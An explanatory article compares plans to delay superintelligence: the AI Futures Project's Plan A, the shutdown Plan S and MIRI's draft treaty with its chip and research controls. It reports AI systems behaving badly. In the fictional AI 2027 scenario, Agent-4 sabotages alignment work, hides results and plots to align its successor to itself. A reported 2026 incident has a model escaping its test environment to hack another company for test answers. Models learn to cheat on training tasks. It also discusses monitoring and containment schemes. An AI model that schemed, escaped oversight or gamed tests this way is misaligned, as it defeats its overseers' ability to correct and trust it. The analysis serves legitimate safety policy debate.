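# Short slowdown or long prevention: plans that delay superintelligence until it can be aligned

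## What a pause on superintelligence is meant to buy

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is substantially better than all humans at essentially every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the head of one of those companies have called for slowing or stopping this work. Their proposals range from a six-month pause to a permanent ban. Most are meant to give people time to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence.

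Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with not doing so. That last condition is most of what makes alignment difficult. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of data, reward the behaviour they want, and test the result, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The tests only show how the system behaves while it is being tested. A capable system that had picked up some other aim in training, and could tell when people were watching, might behave well only for as long as it had to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, calls such cases hidden failures. In a July 2026 podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, he gave them as a core reason why developers cannot simply patch each fault as it appears, since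 some of the worst would appear only when it was too late.

Writers define superintelligence differently, which affects how their dates should be read. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) counts any AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. That is closer to top-expert-level AI, which matches or beats the best human experts at almost all cognitive tasks but is not yet superintelligent. The gap between the two levels matters for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China to advance AI slowly. Under the deal, superintelligence would arrive about ten years after the start, and about five of those years would fall between top-expert-level AI and superintelligence.

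Companies could well reach superintelligence before they solve alignment. More capable systems attract customers and investors at once, while the only visible result of good alignment work may be that no disaster happens. Safer methods may also cost more or reduce performance, which researchers call the safety tax. Kokotajlo compares the extra cost to the price of seat belts and airbags in a car. A developer who accepts this tradeoff risks falling behind one who does not. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, though he otherwise defends his company's record of building carefully. Governments face a similar pressure. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026).

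AI may also shorten the time available by taking over AI research. If an AI can do the work of the engineers who improve it, the next version arrives sooner and does the same work faster. The resulting rapid rise in capability is called an intelligence explosion. Hamamoto reproduces the AI Futures Project's timetable for one in a world with no slowdown. AI fully automates programming in early 2030, and research on AI software then runs at 5 times its present speed. It reaches 25 times by the middle of that year and 250 times by the end, when top-expert-level AI is doing the research. Superintelligence follows in early 2031, at 10,000 times. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, quotes the project's estimate of only two months between top-expert-level AI and superintelligence. These figures come from a model and its makers' judgement, and nobody has observed anything like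 the later steps. If they are roughly right, people would have about two months to use the most useful AI assistants for alignment research before something far more dangerous superseded them.

The worry doesn't depend on the feedback loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can stand in for human researchers, it could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if it never speeds up its own improvement and computing power stops growing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the whole scenario implausible and does not believe that superintelligence implies anything near omnipotence. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, but grants that people who disagree with him about that should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. That seems right, because a pause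 of any length has serious downsides, which are justified only if superintelligence is both fairly near and dangerous.

A pause beginning in late 2026 would start from systems that already do much of the work of building AI. The strongest act as agents that can take a goal, plan, write and run programs, and correct their own mistakes over many steps. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI does most of the programming at the large AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line. He saw similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics, and by September he judged that progress since the summer had become drastically fast. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. That pipeline is not yet fully automated, and Kokotajlo puts even odds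 on it being so by the end of 2028.

### Two clocks

"Pause" can refer to two lengths of time. The holding time is how long the most capable AI stays at one level. The time to superintelligence is how long it takes from the start of an agreement until somebody builds a superintelligence. Plan A, for example, combines a short opening halt with a long wait for superintelligence.

In the scenario that illustrates Plan A, the two governments stop all new training runs in 2029 for about a year. Training resumes in 2030, and companies raise capabilities gradually. Before each advance, they must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to train or use. In 2035 AI reaches top-expert level, and the governments halt further advances for about five years. Superintelligence comes in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement,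 it would otherwise have come in 2030. Plan A's "pause" could therefore refer to the one-year halt in training, the five-year halt at top-expert level or the ten-year delay of superintelligence.

Press accounts have given nearly all of these. Semafor described a pause of "a couple of years". Axios' *First look* (2026) led with the advice to slow everything down and gave 2040 as the target. Even Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the world would spend about ten years at the top-human level, twice as long as in the scenario's chapters. "Slowdown" is not a much better label. Rodriguez and Cox note that the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown.

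Plan S, the same authors' shutdown alternative, is temporary in the version they prefer, although *Executive summary* calls it a complete and permanent pause. Governments would halt capability growth for at least three to five years, at least three times as long as Plan A's opening halt. They would then let capabilities rise to top-expert level and later to superintelligence, much more slowly than under Plan A. Plan A's later hold can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the slowdown could last longer than the shutdown.

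### Where to stop, and who does the research

Neither label nor length reliably separates the plans, so it helps to compare the level of AI capability at which each would make its long stop. Plan A would stop at top-expert level, after five years of careful progress. Supporters of Plan S would stop near the level AI has reached when the agreement begins, as would the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about unaligned superintelligence.

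The plans also differ on whether people or AI systems should do most of the alignment research. An AI-assisted slowdown ("the short plan") slows or briefly pauses development and gives much of the research to AI. It may last from a few months to about ten years. A prevention plan ("the long plan") stops progress toward superintelligence until people have learned to align it, which may take decades. Plan A is a short plan, at the long end of that range, and MIRI's proposal is a long plan. Plan S can be either, depending on how long its supporters would keep delaying superintelligence and how much they would eventually rely on stronger AI.

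The level at which AI development pauses largely determines who does the alignment research. Pausing near today's level means doing without top-expert-level AI, though existing systems could still assist. Getting that help requires building the more capable AI first and controlling it before anyone knows how to align it. Kokotajlo thinks the help is worth the risk. He doubts that humans alone could finish the research in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years, provided they are themselves aligned and not deceiving anyone.

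In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Nate Soares of MIRI expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like present methods, and he doubts people who had come so far would listen. He still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

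More time would seem better on any view if it had no drawbacks. Two drawbacks concern the agreement itself: agreement decline, in which an international slowdown or halt collapses or becomes too weak to work, and covert projects, which are secret efforts to build advanced AI in breach of the agreement. Other drawbacks come from technology. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI (counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP), keeps getting cheaper. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. And if chips pile up during a slowdown, they form a compute overhang, unused computing power that would speed up development if the slowdown ended.

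Plan A turns these costs into a rule of thumb, quoted in *Executive summary*. It recommends Plan S to the extent that people think the deal is stable, and that building more capable AI early in the deal would help little with safety or would add more risk than it removed. It recommends Plan A if they expect an unstable deal and think early progress would be helpful and safe. The paper leans toward Plan A, on the view that even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Under Plan A, the delay is supposed to end in a handover, when people let AI systems direct further AI development or other critical decisions. In the scenario, this happens in 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned.

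### Proposed lengths since 2023

The first widely known proposal was for a short pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. The signatories wanted the six months to draw up shared safety protocols, and did not suggest that anyone could solve alignment in that time.

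In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and have it do much of the remaining work. That is the central idea of the short plan, although OpenAI did not propose a pause. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after setting it up.

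Campaigners meanwhile asked for much longer pauses. In October 2024 the advocacy group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first phase is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. No government has adopted it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition with no fixed length, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, but no prohibition has followed. The next month MIRI researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty, still in draft, for a halt that MIRI expects might have to last decades.

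By September 2026, the idea had reached legislators. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders had presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. That same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions.

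The AI industry's favoured word in 2026 is "pacing". In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability get built, and treats an outright pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Amodei's September essay called for slowing the rate of improvement, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should police itself.

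At the end of November Amodei followed up with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps, and disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On the same day OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and loosen them as confidence in safety grows. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Under such a scheme, the length of the delay depends on how quickly laboratories can produce the evidence and on who judges it.

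## How a short slowdown would work, step by step

In every version of the short plan, developers slow down, have AI systems they do not fully trust do alignment research, and use the results to build systems they can trust more. They repeat this until they are confident enough to let AI take over. The AI Futures Project has written two detailed scenarios of this kind, which differ mainly in how much time people get. In one, a company slows down for a few months during a race. In the other, the United States and China agree to take about ten years.

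### A few months: the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month forecast with two endings, one in which the leading AI company races on and one in which it slows down. That company is OpenBrain, a fictional American firm whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and they make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week.

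Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the company could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. It ends up wanting to keep doing AI research and gaining influence, and it secretly plans to align its successor to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the copies had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also repeatedly detect thoughts of deception and takeover, though such probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could let China take the lead.

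In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down.

OpenBrain then makes its AI weaker and easier to read. It cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 had used to communicate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies about their earlier work, and the copies contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story. Agent-4 turns out to have mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of reading an AI's thoughts from its inner workings, and to have hidden the results. The company shuts Agent-4 down, restarts older models and trains a replacement, Safer-1, which must think in written English.

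Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training environment is largely the same as Agent-4's. It is safe to use only if its written reasoning is a faithful record of its thinking, without euphemisms or hidden codes. The researchers therefore never reward it for having thoughts that look nice. They try many training methods, read Safer-1's reasoning to see how well it has learned the intended goals, and eventually find a method that works. Safer-2, ready by January 2028, is aligned, and people can read its reasoning. Safer-3, in February, uses a more powerful design whose thoughts people cannot follow. Safer-2 can follow them, so any confidence in Safer-3 depends on Safer-2 being aligned. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, which arrives in April.

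By that point the human researchers cannot keep up. AIs have written most of the safety case and tests. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind for OpenBrain to stop again.

The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months from December 2027, when it arrives in the racing ending. The delay is twice OpenBrain's initial lead, and DeepCent catches up before the end of the year. OpenBrain gets ahead again only because the president has used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to shut down the projects of the five American companies trailing it. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Diplomats discuss pausing AI development with China, among other options, but no pause follows.

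The story ends happily for America, with a good deal of luck. The Chinese AI is also misaligned, and it secretly makes a deal with Safer-4 that betrays its own government. The authors say repeatedly that they are not recommending any of this. It was their best guess at how people might muddle through from a bad starting point, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. They also say that many people, most notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it.

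They had also tried to write an ending they did endorse, but gave up because they could not make it feel realistic. In that version, both countries' leading projects stop when they find evidence of egregious misalignment, and people, rather than AIs, negotiate a treaty to pause smarter-than-human AI. The pause lasts 1 to 20 years, or longer. Leading experts pursue many approaches to alignment at once, possibly with help from AI, and a large fraction of humanity gets some say in what the resulting AI should aim for. Plan A, published fifteen months later, includes many of the same ideas.

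### About ten years: Plan A

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, though only as the least bad plan it knows of. Plan A's slowdown starts at an earlier stage than OpenBrain's, before AI has fully automated even programming.

In 2029 the two governments halt new training runs. They use the time to account for their chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Until it works, nobody can safely resume training, because each country would have to assume that the other was racing ahead in secret. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, describes it as basically an arms-control deal, which lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

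Rodriguez and Cox explain that under the deal, each government supervises its own companies and can see what the other government's companies are doing. The deal creates no global regulator. The companies publish almost everything about how they train AI, including their alignment techniques, but keep conversations with customers private. Outsiders can then look for dangerous practices that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose.

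From 2030 to 2035, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train more capable AI under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. Each rise is safe only if existing controls would hold against a more capable AI trying to get round them. Kokotajlo therefore puts control first in the order of work he gives in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the full version of his July interview. Several AIs from different companies monitor everything each AI does. Developers also train some AIs to misbehave without getting caught, and strengthen the monitoring wherever those AIs succeed. Kokotajlo thinks this can work for human-level tasks, because a human expert can still say what the correct behaviour would have been.

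He expects the monitoring to show that the AIs are misaligned, as he believes they are now. They might just be dishonest at times because of their training, rather than thoroughly malicious. With the controls in place, researchers could do what he calls ordinary science: change the training, see how the AI changes, and look for better ways to understand its thinking. They would even have time to redesign it from scratch. He is optimistic that after a couple of years and a huge investment, they would have AIs that were "non-robustly virtuous". Such an AI would have an extremely strong aversion to lying, for example, but nobody could guarantee that the aversion would hold in every situation.

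The ceiling stops rising in 2035, at the level of top experts, and AIs at that level take over most of the alignment research. They do not have to be perfectly aligned, but they must be honest enough for people to rely on their work, and many critics doubt they will be. Their abilities stay the same while their numbers grow. Kokotajlo expects the AI population to double once or twice a year as factories produce more chips, and Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which tens of billions of researcher-years go into alignment.

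In the scenario, lie detectors for AI become reliable in 2037. By 2038 alignment is a mature science, and developers can write an AI's goals into it directly instead of training it and hoping it learns the right ones. In the best case, researchers would replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it was aligned, or at least that it would accept correction. The handover comes in 2040, and superintelligence follows soon after.

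Kokotajlo thinks developers will probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design. The total time this would take is one of his reasons for thinking that a few months would not be enough. The table compares the dates in the two scenarios.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown begins | October 2027 | 2029 |
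| AI reaches top-expert level | February 2028 | 2035 |
| Superintelligence arrives | April 2028 | 2040 |
| Superintelligence without the slowdown | December 2027 | 2030 |
| Total delay | about 4 months | about 10 years |
| Time between top-expert level and superintelligence | about 2 months | about 5 years |

Half of Plan A's decade goes on a stage that OpenBrain gets through in two months.

### Why Plan A stops at top-expert level

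Top-expert-level AI is a compromise, since it may be capable enough to do the research and still weak enough to contain. Much weaker AI would be easier to contain, but people would have to do more of the research themselves. A superintelligence could presumably do all of the research, but nobody could contain a misaligned one. Top-expert-level AI would also be fairly close to present systems, so according to Astral Codex Ten, alignment techniques that more or less work today might more or less work on it too.

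Plan A's safety case rests mainly on containment, so it does not rely on those techniques. The AIs work in heavily guarded data centres, and other AIs watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Testers keep trying to defeat the security. Researchers also deliberately make some misaligned AIs, under very strict conditions, to find out what they would do and whether the defences would stop them. If an AI did escape, or made progress towards escaping, people would try to make a deal with it before treating it as an outright enemy.

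A recent incident suggests that security would have to improve a great deal. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test it was taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, Fortune (2026) reported. The model was weaker than the AIs Plan A would have to contain, but its developers were working under commercial pressure and with far less security than the plan calls for, so the incident is more a warning about current practice than a test of Plan A.

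A harder problem is the number and speed of the AIs. People may be able to contain one AI that is only as good as the best human experts, but Kokotajlo is counting on perhaps a billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as people. Agent-4 wasn't a superintelligence either, but it was dangerous, partly because there were so many fast copies and partly because OpenBrain had put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity. Plan A avoids that second mistake by having AIs from other companies and countries do the monitoring, but people would still have to supervise far more work than they could read.

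Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of Plan A's authors, see the same limit as a reason not to build smarter AI. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes their argument, which comes from an alignment roadmap that accompanies the scenario. They expect human understanding to be the bottleneck. More capable AIs would not speed up the research, because people would have to hold them back until someone understood their work well enough to be sure it was right. Greenblatt and Larsen would build smarter AI if they had a way to control it and still get useful work out of it, or if they were confident that it would not scheme against them.

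### The safety tax

Kokotajlo's main example of the safety tax is the way AI systems reason. Current systems write out much of their thinking in ordinary language, and on long enough tasks they depend on these notes to remember what they were doing. He compares this to a person who forgets everything and then finds a note from their earlier self. An AI that relies on such notes would find it hard to carry out a complicated plot without leaving evidence in them. Developers could instead let an AI pass its thoughts forward in its own internal representations, which researchers call neuralese. This might be more efficient, but people couldn't read it.

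Kokotajlo supposes, for illustration, that neuralese is five times as efficient as readable reasoning. A developer who stuck to readable reasoning would then need about five times as much compute to get the same capability. If the available compute doubled every year, making up the difference would take about two years and four months, since a factor of five is about 2.3 doublings. If it doubled twice a year, it would take about fourteen months. Either delay is far longer than a company's two-month lead, but a ten-year slowdown has room for several.

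OpenBrain gives up research speed when it goes back to AIs that reason in written English. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, but Safer-1 speeds it up only 20 times, which is slower by a factor of three and a half. OpenBrain survives this loss by taking over its American competitors' compute, which a company could not normally count on doing.

Another part of the tax is careful work that developers skip when they are in a hurry. Kokotajlo thinks companies probably train AI on many programming exercises that can't be solved in the intended way. An AI gets rewarded on these only if it cheats, so it learns to cheat. Companies look for such exercises and remove or repair them, but a perfectly clean set is not their highest priority while they are racing.

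AI companies have increasingly acknowledged that they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. According to Fortune, companies want rules that apply to all of them at once, with some way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

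An agreement like Plan A makes the tax easier to accept by imposing it on every company. For instance, the two governments could ban neuralese and let companies make up the lost performance with more chips. The publication rule also helps, because companies would gain less from looking for faster but more dangerous methods if they could not keep them to themselves. But they would also have less reason to develop new safety methods, which they would have to share too, so Plan A would have governments subsidise alignment research heavily.

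The length of a slowdown is therefore a poor measure of how much it improves safety. Ten years in which nobody paid for safer designs could easily achieve less than five years in which everyone did. The kind of AI people had been studying would also matter, since some of what they learned about one kind of system might not apply to the next.

### The handover

Plan A ends with people deliberately giving up some of their control. In the version that Astral Codex Ten describes, aligned AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make everyday policy. If a leader tried to launch nuclear missiles as part of a coup, the AI in charge of them would refuse. The reasoning is that the dangers remaining by then, such as war or the collapse of the agreement, would come from people, and aligned AI could prevent them. This argument is good only if the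 AIs really are aligned, because otherwise people would already have given them the means to resist correction.

The handover does not have to lead straight to superintelligence. An alignment method can be good enough for top-expert-level AI but not for something much smarter. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion begins soon after the handover, but Astral Codex Ten says this is for narrative flow. If the AIs reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

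Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap makes the most detailed argument about when to hand the work over to AI. It is a rough draft, and it assumes that a responsible company is only one to twelve months ahead of its competitors, which is a harder situation than Plan A's. The company would stop raising its AI's general capability at the lowest level at which the AI could, if aligned, take over AI research and the continuing safety work. It would use most of its lead at that level to make the AI more trustworthy and better at safety research, and then hand over to it without raising its general capability further.

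The argument for waiting until that level is that more capable AI helps more with the research. Once AI can do everything the job requires, further gains in capability mostly add danger. Keeping people in charge would also slow the research, because AIs could work much faster, and competitors would be catching up in the meantime. A company with a longer lead could stop earlier. The roadmap favours using AI for the research, but *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* quotes its warning that the most likely result of the plan, a slowdown lasting only months, is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

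A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, reaches a similar view of how capable the AI should be. It argues that an AI able to replace human experts would probably have to be nearly as capable as the best of them. Ideally it would be no smarter, and would make up the difference with speed and knowledge. The commenter wanted more than three years before anyone had to build substantially superhuman AI. Plan A would allow that much time, unlike the slowdown in *AI 2027*.

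Wherever people stop and hand over to AIs, those AIs must be good at more than following instructions, because they will build their own successors, and those will build others. Greenblatt's test is whether the first ones are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each new generation more so. If they aren't, small faults could grow with every generation, and there might be nobody left in a position to notice them. The AIs would also face some philosophical questions that no experiment can settle. In a discussion of Plan A, one of its authors at the AI Futures Project agreed that making AI competent at such questions may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The plan relies largely on many people having years to work on the problem with roughly human-level AIs.

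Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies will deliberately choose when to hand over to AIs. They expect companies to increase capability too quickly while insisting that people remain in charge, until people can't keep up and the AIs are in control in practice. Much the same happens in the final months of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's staff fall further behind the research even as AIs tutor them, and nobody decides to hand over.

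## How a long prevention plan would work, step by step

A long prevention plan stops AI development well before the handover, so nobody would have to contain top-expert-level AIs or work out whether to trust their research. But governments would have to stop every serious developer in the world, possibly for decades.

The most detailed plan of this kind is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles, with notes on precedents, mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control. Its four authors call its numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

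The two versions set nearly the same limits but differ in which countries make the decisions. Under the earlier one, countries would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Under the later one, the United States and China would lead a coalition. They would at first be the only members of its Executive Council and would have to agree on every decision. A technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate monitoring and adjust the detailed rules, and either government could veto its decisions. Other countries would have little say but would have a reason to join, because only coalition members could own or run large numbers of AI chips.

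### Limits on training

The plan limits training compute because inspectors can measure it. Ideally, it would limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training the AI.

| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
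| Above 10^23 FLOP, when training an existing model further | Banned |

The draft would set a low limit on training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the draft from May 2026, gives an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Under the agreement, no company could repeat GPT-4's training. But a new model at the limit could outperform older models of the same size, because training methods have improved.

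The plan limits further training separately because developers have already built many large models. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 above the 10^24 level, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not realistically take those copies back, but they might be able to stop people from making them much more capable.

For a run in the monitored range, developers would have to hand over their code and give inspectors supervised access to their data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. That is stricter than the earlier version, under which a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The technical staff could halt a run that began to show worrying abilities. In an emergency, their director could also tighten the thresholds immediately, but the Executive Council would have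 to approve the change for it to last more than 30 days.

### Finding and watching the chips

Limits on training are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect some academics but very few hobbyists. A training run of the banned size would take about two years on a cluster just under the limit.

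Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, with inspectors on site. A smaller group of chips might have to move to a monitored facility, where the owner could use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

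To find existing chips, governments would use sales records, compulsory reporting, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with people who build data centres. The authors think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The legal limit is therefore far below the cluster size they are confident inspectors could find. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) argued that chips this expensive belong mostly to companies, which would generally obey the law or employ somebody willing to report them. That may be true of companies, but it is less reassuring if a government wants to hide chips.

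New chips should be easier to track. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make nearly all of the main processors, so monitors could record what leaves each one. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit annual production, to keep a country from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

Inspectors would still have to check what the known chips were doing. They could measure power use, install cameras or rerun a sample of the work an operator had declared. They could also require slow connections between groups of chips. This would interfere with training large models but leave the use of finished models mostly unaffected, because chips exchange much more data during training. Scher describes these methods as early-stage research and isn't sure that slow connections would still work if developers got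 better at training across scattered sites. If no method gave enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off.

### Restricting research

The draft also restricts research, because algorithmic progress would otherwise undermine the limits on compute. The restrictions cover major improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways of training it across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which no member country could carry out, fund, teach or publish.

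Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they worked next, and place auditors in organisations that might be continuing the work. By one estimate, the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

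There are precedents for this, though they aren't entirely comforting. After the Cold War, an international centre gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. According to the draft's notes, a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new kind of AI, and projects that small would be some of the hardest to rule out.

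### Enforcement against those who refuse

If one member suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would have to rely on their own spies and on each other's fear of what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

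If a country or company kept working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. These measures would also apply to countries that had never signed. A government using force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

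Similar treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. This plan states them explicitly, on the theory that a clear threat would be a better deterrent, and cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran has no nuclear weapons. It's hard to imagine China or the United States, which do, accepting a strike on its own data centres as proportionate, even if it had signed the treaty.

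A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large groups of chips or permanently disable them. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

### Introducing the agreement in stages

No government is close to signing any of this, so the paper sketches a six-stage path as one possibility, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, promising among other things not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical services. They would also start tracking chips within their own borders. In the second stage they would set up secure communication channels, disclose their most important AI systems to each other every year,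 and give notice of large training runs. Then they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance.

The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth stage would be for research on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would bring. In the sixth, people would build superintelligence safely, so the plan postpones it rather than abandoning it.

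The authors give no dates for these stages, and a gradual start conflicts with some of their other arguments. They warn that delay would let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. They also want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous AI, because the draft controls training much more tightly than the use of finished models. Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises governments against taking smaller steps first because, it says, the situation is already out of hand. MIRI answers that political will can appear suddenly, such as after a crisis or a near miss. In that case, the early stages would already have given governments some of the tools they needed.

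### What would stay legal

People could still use existing AI. Companies could keep running the versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT that they had when the agreement began, and users could look for better ways to prompt them. Developers could train small models freely and medium-sized ones with approval.

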